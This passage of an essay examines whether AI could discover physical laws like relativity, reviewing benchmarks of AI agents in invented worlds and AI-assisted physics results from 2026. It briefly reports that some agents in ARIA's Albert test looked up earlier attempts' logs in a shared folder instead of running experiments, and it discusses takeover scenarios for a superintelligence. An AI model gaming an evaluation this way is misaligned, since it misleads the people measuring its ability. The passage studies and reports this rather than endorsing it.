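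But a small error can still be strong evidence if the measurements are good enough. In 1895 the astronomer Simon Newcomb put Mercury's anomaly at about 41 arcseconds, with an uncertainty of about two. If his errors followed a bell curve, the formula that measured the evidence against Kepler's circle gives

$$\frac{41^2}{2\times2^2\times\ln 2} \approx 300 \text{ bits}$$

against Newton's theory with only the known planets. A machine that weighed evidence properly would have been certain that something was missing, though not whether it was matter or a new law.

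Zahavy's argument also applies better to a network trained on orbits than to a language model. A language model's errors are wrong guesses about the next word, and the physics texts of 1911 contained an obvious conflict between special relativity and Newton's gravity. Zahavy concedes that a model might find such a contradiction, much as it finds a bug in a program. He also thinks that a model given the assumptions Einstein had in 1915 could plausibly derive general relativity, but he claims that it couldn't have come up with those assumptions, particularly the equivalence principle.

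Testing this claim requires a cutoff earlier than 1911, because a model that passed Hassabis's original test could have read about the step that Zahavy considers impossible for it.

### Does the jump need a body?

Zahavy believes Einstein made the jump by imagining what it would feel like to fall. Because a language model has only words, he proposes connecting AI to "world models", programs that simulate a physical environment and let an agent act inside it. Google DeepMind's Genie is an early example. An AI could then cut the cable of a simulated elevator and observe what happens.

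Imagining a physical sensation, such as falling, may well be a good way to find new principles, but one physicist's account of his thinking can't show that it's the only way. Richard Feynman later derived general relativity from the properties of a massless particle, without needing to imagine a fall. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, describe a reply by Zheng-Xin that makes this point. They also describe a reply by Michael Farmer, who argues that some abduction consists of recognising that two separately developed ideas are the same. The equality of gravitational and inertial mass may be an example, and a person can recognise it from a diagram or an equation without any physical sensation.

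Balani and Panda's own counterexample is Max Planck, who introduced the quantum in 1900. He was trying to explain how much energy a hot object radiates at each frequency. Classical physics gives each mode of vibration an average energy of $k_B T$, and because there is no limit to the number of high-frequency modes, the total is infinite. Planck assumed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of $h\nu$, which makes the average

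$$\frac{h\nu}{e^{h\nu/k_BT}-1}$$

At low frequencies this is almost the same as the classical value. When $h\nu$ is ten times $k_BT$, it is less than a two-thousandth of the classical value, so the total stays finite. Planck reached this result by counting the ways to divide energy among vibrating objects, without imagining how anything felt.

The example does count against the need for a body, but Balani and Panda draw a more doubtful lesson from it. They say that the prediction of infinite energy forced Planck to abandon the old rules, and conclude that a system can invent a new principle only if being wrong has physical consequences for it. According to historians, Planck was responding mainly to new measurements of infrared radiation, which disagreed with the formula he had been defending. He found a formula that fitted, then spent about two months looking for a reason it should be true.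 The infinite energy became famous as a problem only several years later. So Planck did have an error signal, and symbolic regression might have found his formula from the same data, but the assumption about units of energy was the hard part.

The claim about cost has other problems. Balani and Panda prove that the probabilities a language model assigns to the next word depend only on its parameters, settings and input text, not on whether its guesses are right. But the same is true of any program. When a model runs an experiment and its prediction fails, the result becomes part of its input and can change its next answer. Training also penalises mistakes.

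The paper's empirical evidence comes from a separate study of Llama models. The largest model got 100% of questions right when it could rely on established results, but only 17% when it had to extrapolate to unfamiliar conditions, and its confidence was almost the same in both cases. A scientist who can't tell when they are guessing will have trouble knowing which rule to give up. But this doesn't show that the remedy has to be a physical cost, and Balani and Panda say they haven't tested whether their proposed remedy would work.

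### What kind of discovery is missing

Shalyt and colleagues agree that AI hasn't produced anything like relativity, without claiming that it can't. They sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories:

| Category | Human examples | AI examples |
|---|---|---|
| A: a new solution or capability | Transistors | Protein and weather prediction |
| B: a new equation or law | Kepler's laws, the Higgs mechanism | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
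| C: a new mathematical framework | Calculus, field theory | None yet |

Shalyt and colleagues put general relativity in category C, though Einstein borrowed most of its mathematics. They think the missing skills are asking the right question, inventing a principle to guide the search, and keeping a risky hypothesis long enough to test it.

Mathematics provides some evidence that the gap is narrowing. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the study of the orbit-predicting transformer, told *Nature* this was a real conceptual advance. He said the AI had introduced some small new abstractions rather than simply searching by brute force. The AI was still combining ideas from the existing literature, and Erdős had supplied the question.

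A system that looks only for better predictions would miss some discoveries. Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory, in its final form, made the same predictions as special relativity, but Einstein's version was better because it needed no ether. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) surveys fourteen automated discovery systems, from BACON to recent AI scientists, and finds none that replaces a theory that already fits the data with one that fits equally well but has less structure. It also notes that physicists proposed some particles to make their theories consistent, years before experiments found them. That supports Zahavy's view that fitting data isn't enough, but the physicists were guided by mathematics, not by imagined sensations.

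### Recognising a better theory, or remembering it

Language models can explain why Einstein's theory was better than Lorentz's, but their training data includes that judgement. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* describes a small experiment to find out how much of this ability is memory. An OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters had to identify which of two candidate theories reinterpreted the existing physics, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers used three episodes from history and two they constructed. They tested each episode with the real names, then with every name replaced by a meaningless one, and finally with the meaningless names but without the statistics on how well each theory fitted.

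| Episode | Real names | Replaced names | Replaced names, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two constructed episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The researchers conclude that the model behaved as though it was recalling these five episodes, not judging them, and they don't claim that this holds for other episodes. Relativity seems to be an exception, but they think the model recognised it from the factor $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$, which appears throughout the theory whatever the symbols are called. Outside relativity, the model got only 17 of the 48 trials with replaced names right, which is worse than guessing.

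Memory probably isn't the whole explanation. The model also scored 83% on the constructed episodes when it saw the original names, and it can't have read about those episodes because the researchers made them up. Names indicate what a quantity is and how it should behave, and a physicist without them might do badly too. The model is also much smaller than the leading ones, and twelve repeats of the same question are much weaker evidence than twelve different questions.

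The relativity result is still a reason for caution about trying to avoid training a model on old books. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues proposed rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical vocabulary, so that modern models could attempt them. This could work for obscure results, but relativity is so famous that a model may recognise it from a single expression.

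## AI agents searching for the laws of invented worlds

It's hard to test whether a model could have discovered relativity if it can recognise the theory from a single expression. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a law, building it into a simulation and asking a model to find it. Nobody has written about the law, so the model can't remember it, and researchers don't have to worry about later text leaking into the training data, as they do in the Einstein test. They can also choose whether the model only receives recordings or can run experiments.

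People invent the laws of these worlds, so the laws usually resemble something in a textbook. If gravity seems to behave oddly, an agent can test ideas that physicists have already written about, such as invisible matter or an extra dimension. Working out which one fits takes inference, but the agent usually doesn't have to invent a concept as new as curved spacetime once was.

### Albert's five worlds

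ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, built a test of this kind. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes Albert, an agent that divides the work of a laboratory between several roles, all played by a language model. After some initial exploration, a "theorist" proposes hypotheses and experiments, a "director" picks one to test, and a "technician" runs it. They repeat this until the director decides to submit a theory or 24 hours pass.

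Albert explored five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth and between three and six instruments. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and kept the best run. These were the results for two of the newest models it tried:

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relationships | All rules but one | All rules |
| Chemistry | All five rules | Two rules |
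| Ecology, genetics, physics | At most three of five in each | At most three of five in each |

ARIA tests the common objection that language models can find only simple variations on rules they have already seen. GPT-5.5's result in chemistry is evidence against this, but it's hard to tell how strong, because ARIA keeps the rules secret and outsiders can't judge how far they are from textbook chemistry. The secrecy is reasonable, since future models might otherwise train on the rules.

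The scoring was also generous. ARIA didn't penalise wrong rules, so an agent could get full marks by submitting fifty guesses, five of them right, without knowing which five were right. Gemini and GPT models counted the correct rules, although people checked many of the results. Keeping the best of three runs also raises the scores. If an agent has a 40% chance of finding each of five rules, independently, it finds two per run on average, but its best run out of three averages about 2.9.

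In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments, and ARIA had to block their access. Although the laws are invented and so don't appear in old books, agents could still find them in a shared folder.

### Reading about a world without touching it

Albert always had instruments. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, gave models only ten to twelve written observations of each world. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts at three worlds:

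- In one, force equals mass times velocity. A pushed block moves at full speed immediately and stops as soon as the push ends.
- Another follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier things fall faster and smoke rises because that is its nature.
- In "Decay World", pendulum swings, temperatures, spins and orbits all shrink by 1% per second.

Before collecting data, Zhang recorded the prompts, predictions and pass criteria in a file with a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes. A model first had to find rules that explained the observations, then state them precisely, then use them to predict new situations. Each stage used a fresh session, so only the written answer carried over. Two language models judged the answers. If they disagreed on more than a quarter of the answers, a person reviewed the disagreements. To pass, a model had to succeed at all three stages, and in the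 first two worlds its rules also had to be well organised.

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force equals mass times velocity | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The totals leave out some successes. In the first world, GPT-5.5 found the right rules and applied them correctly every time, but failed three attempts because its list of rules was badly organised. Gemini's knowledge of physics misled it in four of its five attempts, when it went back to the real law that force equals mass times acceleration.

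In Decay World, the models made 60 numerical predictions. They always got the direction of change right, but got the amount wrong 23 times, usually because they assumed that energy was what decayed. A spinning top shows the size of the error. Its energy is proportional to the square of its spin, so if energy falls by 1% per second, the fraction of spin left after 100 seconds is

$$\sqrt{0.99^{100}} \approx 0.61$$

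but if the spin itself falls by 1% per second, only 0.37 is left.

I wouldn't put much weight on the zero for Decay World. Under its rule, every directly measurable quantity decays, but a top's spin rate and its time per turn can't both shrink. Both can be measured directly, and each turn takes longer as the top slows. Looking for something more fundamental that decays, such as energy, is a reasonable response to a rule like this.

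More worryingly, when the models reviewed their own work, they reported no errors in at least two-thirds of the flawed attempts in each world. Finding the errors they miss would take another reviewer or an experiment.

Zhang's study comes close to testing "observation alone". GPT-5.5's success in the first world shows that a model can infer an unfamiliar law from a dozen sentences. But someone who knew the law chose those sentences, which describe what happens when a push starts and stops, and how heavy and light bodies respond. The model was reading the results of well-chosen experiments, and a camera left running in that world might not record such informative events.

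### Altered gravity and hidden matter

Other tests let the agent choose its own experiments. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) alters known laws, for example by changing an exponent. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) reports that it has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, which vary in how complicated the law and the system around it are. According to *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), the agent is given the relevant variables, chooses their values, receives the hidden law's output, and has to write down the formula.

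GPT-5 found the correct form of the law in 75.9% of tasks overall but only 40.3% of tasks with complex systems, according to Papernotes' *NewtonBench*. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so newer models can probably do better. Zheng and colleagues also found that the models were extremely sensitive to noise, and that stronger models sometimes did worse when they could run code, because they stopped exploring too early and settled for a poor formula. ARIA likewise found that giving Albert code or long-term memory helped surprisingly little when Albert had to design a material from 40 compounds.

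PhysGym and Gravity-Bench, both from 2025, test narrower skills. PhysGym has 97 problems and varies how much the agent knows in advance, to separate knowledge of physics from skill at discovery. In Gravity-Bench, an agent studies two orbiting bodies with a limited number of observations. Like an astronomer, it can choose when to look but can't move anything. The published scores for both came from models that are now well out of date.

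In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) object that all three benchmarks reveal too much about the form of the answer. In their own 22 worlds, the agent isn't told whether there are invisible bodies, several kinds of particle or a force that varies over time. It places particles in a simulation, chooses when to measure them, and receives their velocities and slightly noisy positions. It then submits an explanation in words and a program that predicts the motion, and passes only if both are good.

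Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on a typical attempt, and half of them at least once in five attempts. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.5 were 22% and 36%. GPT-5.5's predictions were more accurate, but its explanations hardly improved after four rounds of experiments. Claude's kept improving up to the limit of 16 rounds. Both models struggled with worlds that contained something hidden, such as dark matter.

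The scoring of explanations has problems here too. In one world, a Qwen model proposed an inverse-square force and made almost perfect predictions. The judge, another language model, gave the explanation five out of ten because it missed a "fractional Laplacian", a modified version of the usual equation for gravity. In two dimensions, that equation gives a force proportional to $r^{2\alpha-3}$, where $\alpha$ is an adjustable number. If $\alpha$ is one half, this is exactly an inverse-square force, so the judge may have marked down a correct law.

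All these agents knew there was a law to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) instead tests models as they freely explore simulated scenes. One scene, the control, is a room with ordinary physics, which can show whether a model reports strange physics where there is none. Fourteen others each have one altered physical law.

### How an agent missed a changing force

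One of Wiemann and colleagues' public worlds shows how an agent can go wrong even when it has all the experiments it needs. A particle fixed at the centre exerts a force on a movable probe, and the strength of this force swings back and forth over time:

$$G(t) = G_0\cos(\omega t + \varphi)$$

For half of each cycle the force pulls the probe in, and for the other half it pushes the probe away.

Claude Opus 4.7 solved this world in one run. It released probes from several positions, measured them at various times, and noticed that their velocities oscillated. It then measured over much longer periods, concluded that the force depended on time, fitted the numbers, and submitted the right answer after four rounds.

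In another run, the same model began in a similar way but focused on the probes' initial motion, which suggested a constant force that weakens in proportion to distance. It tested this idea with measurements at very short times, when the oscillation doesn't show. When its request to fit the numbers failed with an error, it measured at even shorter times, and after five rounds it confidently submitted the wrong law.

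A short calculation shows why those measurements couldn't help. Suppose that the force starts at full strength and the probe starts at rest and doesn't move far. The distance it moves, compared with the distance under a constant force, is about

$$1 - \frac{(\omega t)^2}{12}$$

After a twentieth of a cycle, the probe has moved 0.992 times as far as a constant force would have moved it. The noise in the measurements would easily hide a difference of less than 1%.

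The agent had found an effective law, accurate for the short times it had examined. Someone with only a film of those moments couldn't have done better, but the agent had eleven rounds left and could have waited longer before measuring. Wiemann and colleagues cite a study of AI agents in eight scientific fields, which found that the agents ignored evidence in 68% of their reasoning records and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%.

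### Does it help to intervene?

Wiemann and colleagues also tested the agents with starting positions chosen at random instead of by the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did worse with random experiments than with their own, while the open-source models did about equally badly with both. Mandve and Fernando (2026), who tested older models on NewtonBench in *Explore, Then Commit*, found little benefit from choosing experiments carefully. When GPT-4.1 could run code, it recovered 11 of 24 laws from random measurements and 10 of 24 with either of two methods for choosing informative ones. But in every case a program had first varied the inputs one at a time, and those measurements may have supplied most of the useful evidence.

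Neither study tests observation alone, because random experiments are still experiments. Suppose that in some natural system every body's mass $m$ happens to be proportional to its distance $r$ from the centre, so that $m = kr$. Then

$$\frac{Gm}{r^2} = \frac{Gk}{r}$$

and someone who only watches can't tell whether the force depends on mass at all. An experimenter who picks masses and distances at random will soon put a heavy body close to the centre and find out.

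The most direct comparison between watching and intervening tested whether agents could find causes rather than physical laws. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) simulated networks of four to seven variables in which some affect others. An agent saw 15 to 50 rows of data and had to draw an arrow from each cause to its effect. In one condition it had only these data, while in the other it could also set a few variables to values it chose and see what changed. The scores below combine the share of the agent's arrows that were right with the share of true arrows it found. Random guessing scored 23.6%.

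| Method | Watching only | With interventions |
|---|---|---|
| PC, a standard statistical algorithm | 13.6% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with statistical tools | 13.3% | 18.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1% | 31.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with statistical tools | 15.0% | 28.0% |

PC's score tripled when it could intervene, using a very simple rule for choosing what to change. The causal hierarchy theorem would lead us to expect this, because observational data often don't show which way a causal arrow points. The language models could make the same interventions but gained much less from them, apparently because they couldn't interpret the results.

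Sonnet's score from watching alone looks surprisingly high, but the benchmark may have contained a clue. Every variable in a network seems to have the same amount of random noise, so variables further along a chain of causes tend to vary more. Jonas Peters and Peter Bühlmann proved in 2014 that with equal noise, enough observational data determine every arrow in a network like this. Both models are also much weaker than the latest ones. In DiscoverPhysics, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 passed less than 2% of the worlds on a typical attempt.

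People do benefit from choosing their own tests. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) asked 306 adults to work out which of four objects switched on a machine. Some chose which objects to try, while others watched a recording of someone else's tries. When the machine needed two objects at once, 69% of those who chose identified the right ones, compared with 45% of those who watched. Both groups saw the same results, so the advantage came from testing their own ideas. The language models in the study always chose their own tests, so it can't show whether they benefited in the same way.

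### The missing experiment

No study has turned up that asks the same AI agent to find the same physical laws with and without the ability to intervene. It would be fairly cheap to run, because simulators like the one in DiscoverPhysics already exist. The agent would face each invented world under four conditions, with the same number of measurements and the same noise:

- A *watcher* receives recordings of bodies moving on their own.
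- An *astronomer* chooses where and when to look, but can't move anything.
- A *reader* receives the results of experiments that another agent chose.
- An *experimenter* sets up its own.

If the reader did much better than the watcher, that would show how much more experiments reveal than undisturbed motion. If the experimenter did better still, that would show the value of choosing tests to suit its own hypotheses, as in the study of people. The astronomer's results would show how much of the benefit an agent can get without touching anything, which matters because much of what we know about gravity came from observing the sky.

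The test would need more worlds than DiscoverPhysics has. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the pass rate from 25% to 50%, researchers would need about 55 worlds per condition. The motion in the recordings would also have to vary from world to world. For example, an agent can distinguish a spring force from an inverse-square force if it sees circular orbits of several sizes, but not if they are all the same size.

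For each recording, the researchers should also calculate how many bits of evidence it provides for the true law over its main rivals. If the watcher fails even though the recording provides hundreds of bits, a more intelligent agent might succeed with the same data. Greater intelligence wouldn't help if the recording provides only a small fraction of a bit, as the video of the apple does for Einstein's theory over Newton's.

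## Whether the need for experiments would slow a superhuman AI

In Yudkowsky's story about the alien message, humans conclude that their universe is a simulation on the aliens' computers and that humans think far faster than the aliens. The story ends with the humans taking over the aliens' world. According to the ending on Read the Sequences, the takeover lasts three of the aliens' days and half a billion human years, which makes the humans about 60 billion times faster.

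The story is a warning about AI, with people in the aliens' place. Its general argument is that a mind that learns more from each observation will understand the world sooner than its rivals. It can then make plans its rivals can't foresee, and carry them out before the rivals respond. If this is right, people could lose control of a superintelligence soon after switching it on, even if they had shown it very little.

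The dispute about the falling apple concerns only the basic laws of physics, but the superintelligence would need data for more than those. It would have to know how complicated things such as alloys, cells, companies and people behave, which hardly anybody can work out from the basic laws. It would need particular facts, such as who owns a certain factory, and it would have to find out whether its plans work. Even Yudkowsky's humans don't manage this by thought alone, since they learn from the aliens' published experiments and get the aliens' laboratories to do work for them.

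### How much being smarter helps

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks that a shortage of data and the time experiments take would limit even a very powerful AI. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) borrows the economic idea of marginal returns, the extra output from adding a little more of one input while everything else stays the same. For example, a farm with one tractor gains a lot from its first driver and almost nothing from its tenth. Amodei suggests asking of any task "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" The economist Benjamin Jones opens a paper on AI with this passage.

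Amodei listed five things that limit what intelligence can achieve. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, so experiments on them take time. Some of the data researchers need don't exist yet. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. People and their laws restrict what anyone can do. Nothing can get round physical limits such as the speed of light.

As an example of missing data, he wrote that particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubted that they would do drastically better if they were superintelligent, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. CERN approved its current accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, in 1994, first ran it in 2008, and hopes to open a larger one in the 2040s. A superintelligence might learn more from the existing collider, because the detectors discard nearly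 all the collisions and a better theory could show which ones to keep. But it would have only faint, indirect evidence of particles too heavy for the collider to make.

Amodei thought the need for experiments would limit AI, but he still guessed that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, partly by inventing quicker experiments. That is about ten times the usual pace.

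The neuroscientist Konrad Kording, in *Intelligence saturation*, expects a firmer limit. Better software can plan a production line, but the factory still needs robots, and a new cure still needs trials on people. A simple formula illustrates the reasoning. Let $P$ stand for physical capacity and $I$ for intelligence, and suppose that neither is any use without the other:

$$Y = \frac{2}{1/P + 1/I}$$

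If physical capacity $P$ and intelligence $I$ both start at 1, output $Y$ is also 1. With physical capacity fixed, ten times as much intelligence raises output to 1.82, and no amount can raise it above 2. If intelligence could substitute for physical capacity, output might instead be $(P+I)/2$. Ten times as much intelligence would then raise output to 5.5, with no ceiling. Much of the disagreement about bottlenecks is over which formula is closer to the truth, that is, how far a clever enough mind can make up for missing experiments.

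Chollet has suggested a different limit, on intelligence itself. Noahpinion quotes him as calling intelligence a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound, so that improving it is like making a ball rounder. He doesn't think people have reached the bound. A mind that makes better use of its data needs new data sooner. A mind at the bound, like Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner, would already get everything it could out of each observation, and could learn faster only by observing more.

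### Where calculation runs out

One way to avoid an experiment is to simulate it. At the end of his post on the falling apple, titotal said that some deductions are impossible without the right observations and equipment. In his follow-up on the limits of deduction today, *Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons* (2023), he discussed computational science.

Physicists have known the equation that governs electrons in ordinary matter since the 1920s, but solving it exactly is usually hopeless. Suppose that a computer describes space with a coarse grid of ten points in each direction. One electron then needs a table of 1,000 numbers. Because each electron's behaviour depends on all the others, $N$ electrons need

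$$1000^N \text{ numbers}$$

A single cobalt atom has 27 electrons, so its table would have $10^{81}$ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Chemists instead use approximations, and the most popular ones describe electrons only by how densely they fill each region. These work well for many purposes and badly for others. For silicon, the simplest ones put the band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry a current, at about half the measured value. Better methods come much closer, but researchers learned which methods to trust by comparing their results with measurements.

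A superintelligence would probably find better approximations, since a better mind should be good at finding patterns. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's shape without solving the equation for its electrons. But it depends on the measured structures it learned from, so it would be less reliable for molecules unlike the ones measured.

### What a real system would start with

titotal concedes that no real AI would be nearly as constrained as the one watching the apple. Companies train AI on much of the scientific literature, which contains the results of millions of experiments that nobody has fully combined. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. Hardly anyone had connected the two. He proposed fish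 oil as a treatment by reading alone, and a small clinical trial later supported him. An AI that had read everything could propose many such ideas in a day, though each would still need its trial.

An AI can also run experiments. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes Logan Wright at Yale, who wants to build experiments in which machines control every input and output, and then put AI in charge of the machines. In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude changes the shape of laser pulses, fires them at a rubidium atom and collects the data. It can do a week of human work in a night. People still had to build the apparatus, and a physicist writing for Science 2.0 says the same is true of AI-run experiments in general.

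Choosing experiments well can save far more time than running them quickly. Suppose that one of 1,024 samples contains an impurity, and that a test for it takes a month. Testing the samples one at a time would take about 43 years on average. Testing a mixture of half the samples, then a mixture of half the remaining candidates, and so on, would take ten months.

A cleverer tester numbers the samples in binary, with ten digits each. For each of the ten positions, the tester mixes a little of every sample that has a 1 there, and tests all ten mixtures at once. The ten results are the digits of the impure sample's number, so the job takes one month. Intelligence has made the search about 500 times faster, but it can't remove the month that the test itself takes. The method works only if exactly one sample is impure and the test never makes mistakes.

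The most important reply for risk is that an AI wouldn't need new fundamental physics to do great harm. People have won wars and defrauded banks without a theory of quantum gravity. Familiar methods also need less testing. If a plan has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of working untested, it succeeds about 11% of the time. If each step is something people already do successfully 99% of the time, the plan succeeds about 90% of the time.

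In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compare a conflict with a superintelligence to a game against a top chess program. Anyone can predict that the program will win, even without being able to predict its moves. On this view, showing that one imagined plan would need years of experiments doesn't show that a superintelligence would be slowed down, because it would choose another plan.

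The comparison with a chess program is a good answer to somebody who feels safe after finding a flaw in one scenario. But it assumes too much as an answer to the view that experiments would be a bottleneck, because a chess program never has to find out how a knight moves. The comparison is fair only for conflicts in which the AI already knows the relevant facts or can learn them quickly.

### Physics problems that an AI can solve by thinking

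Physics can test both views, because by late 2026 AI had become very good at parts of it. One success involves scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to calculate how likely particles are to interact in a given way. For decades, physicists had treated one type of amplitude as zero for gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. According to NDTV's *ChatGPT Spends 12 Hours Reasoning To Derive New Physics Formula*, researchers calculated this amplitude by hand for up to six gluons but couldn't simplify the complicated results.

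OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro then proposed a simple formula for any number of gluons, and a more powerful in-house model proved it, as Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports. Andrew Strominger, one of the physicists, said he and his colleagues might have found the trick the next day, or never. In March, OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) announced a similar result for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

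These discoveries are real, but they are about existing theories. The amplitudes are nonzero only if the particles' momenta are complex numbers, or if spacetime has two dimensions of time, so no accelerator could produce the interactions. The researchers could check the formulas by calculation, without measuring anything.

Low scores on physics benchmarks had suggested that such successes were unusual. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026), physicists, mostly at Yale, audited six benchmarks. Of the 308 apparent errors they classified, only 19 were mistakes by the AI. In 194 cases the question or the official answer was faulty, and in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer. One grader gave no marks for $P/(3\sqrt6)$, although it equals the official answer, $\sqrt6\,P/18$.

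After the audit, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CritPt, a set of research-level problems, rose from 32.3% to 87.5%. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, it rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but this rise is weaker evidence than it looks. It was fair to remove faulty questions, but Ansari and colleagues looked for them only among those the model had failed on every attempt in an earlier run. They removed 86 of the 202 physics questions. The model's original score is equivalent to about 96 right answers, which would be 83% of the remaining 116, so the removals alone could explain the rise. The CritPt result is better evidence, because the model scored 82.6% on 56 of the problems before anyone changed their wording. The auditors had worked out the correct answers themselves.

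Some of the remaining mistakes would matter more in research than in an exam. In a question about a projectile that explodes in flight, GPT-5.6 Sol applied a rule about the centre of mass to the places where the fragments landed, but the rule doesn't apply if the fragments land at different times, as they can. Ansari and colleagues also set AI agents to work on several open problems in theoretical physics. The agents didn't fully solve any of them, although similar agents had solved open problems in mathematics. John Sous, one of the researchers, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, but he thinks interesting physics starts earlier, when somebody meets something confusing and builds a model to explain it.

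### A quantum theory of gravity

In November 2026 the physicist Chandrasekaran used AI to propose a solution to one of the largest open problems in physics, how to combine general relativity with quantum mechanics (*An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, 2026). The usual calculations of how gravitons interact give infinite answers that physicists can't remove. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports that he works at OpenAI, which provided the computing, and that he spent months on the project with its model GPT-6 Astra. The project used about 400 million tokens. Chandrasekaran said that in his work with AI, the scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges the answers, while AI agents calculate, try alternatives and review arguments.

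His theory starts with two events, such as two flashes of light, one after the other. Light spreading out from the first and light converging on the second enclose a region called a causal diamond. He solves some of Einstein's equations on the boundary of this region, then applies quantum mechanics to the quantities that remain free. As a check, he calculates how a pair of gravitons appears and disappears, and gets a finite answer. If he expands the calculation in powers of $G$ first, the answer is infinite.

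A much simpler sum, which isn't from the preprint, shows how the order can matter:

$$\int_1^\infty \frac{dk}{k(1+Gk)} = \ln\left(1+\frac{1}{G}\right)$$

This is finite for any positive $G$. But someone who expands in powers of $G$ before adding up has to start with the integral of $1/k$, which is infinite.

Chandrasekaran also says that he recovers Einstein's equations at low energies and the standard formula for a black hole's entropy, in which the entropy is proportional to the area of the horizon. He finds the same small correction to that formula that the physicist Ashoke Sen had calculated by another method.

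Other physicists quickly objected. Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London wrote that the work is nowhere near a quantum theory of gravity and solves none of the serious problems, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*. He also had Claude review the preprint, and it listed more than ten problems. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* notes that Oppenheim defends a rival theory. The article also lists gaps acknowledged in the preprint: the theory doesn't include matter, one step is only heuristic, and it makes no prediction that anyone can measure today.

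A more specific objection appears in iXBT's *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026). A critic says that Chandrasekaran takes it as an axiom that the choice of coordinates can't affect the physics, as in general relativity, but hasn't proved that any consistent theory satisfies all his axioms. Chandrasekaran says in an appendix that his theory does, so specialists will have to check. If the critic is right, the gap is serious, because it's easy to get finite answers by breaking the rules that make the problem hard.

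Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, dismissed the preprint without examining its argument. In the comments on his post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026), he called it "worthless slop" and said he had seen thousands of similar claims about quantum gravity fail. Those failures are a sensible reason for a busy person not to read the preprint, but they don't identify an error in it. He also pointed out that mathematicians can check an AI's proof with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, while a claim about physics has no such guarantee.

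Woit's post was mainly about OpenAI's claim to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, the framework physicists use for the nuclear forces, exists in a mathematically rigorous sense. 4gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* explains that physicists were already happy with the theory, but mathematicians weren't. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), Woit argued that the proof establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the rules of the related Millennium Prize exclude. In *AI and Chiral Fermions*, he was more interested in another proof that GPT-6 Astra helped produce, about how to define the weak nuclear force on a grid.

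### Checking and measuring

AI has made deriving results and proposing theories much faster, but not finding out whether they are right. Latent Space describes this for the graviton formula, and Woit's post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* quotes OpenAI's dates for the Yang–Mills proof.

| Work | The AI's part | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Gluon formula | Proof in 12 hours | A week of checking and writing |
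| Graviton formula | Under three days | Three weeks of checking |
| Yang–Mills proof | Written proof on 9 September | Lean version on 16 October |
| Chandrasekaran's theory | Months, with a physicist | No measurement can test it yet |

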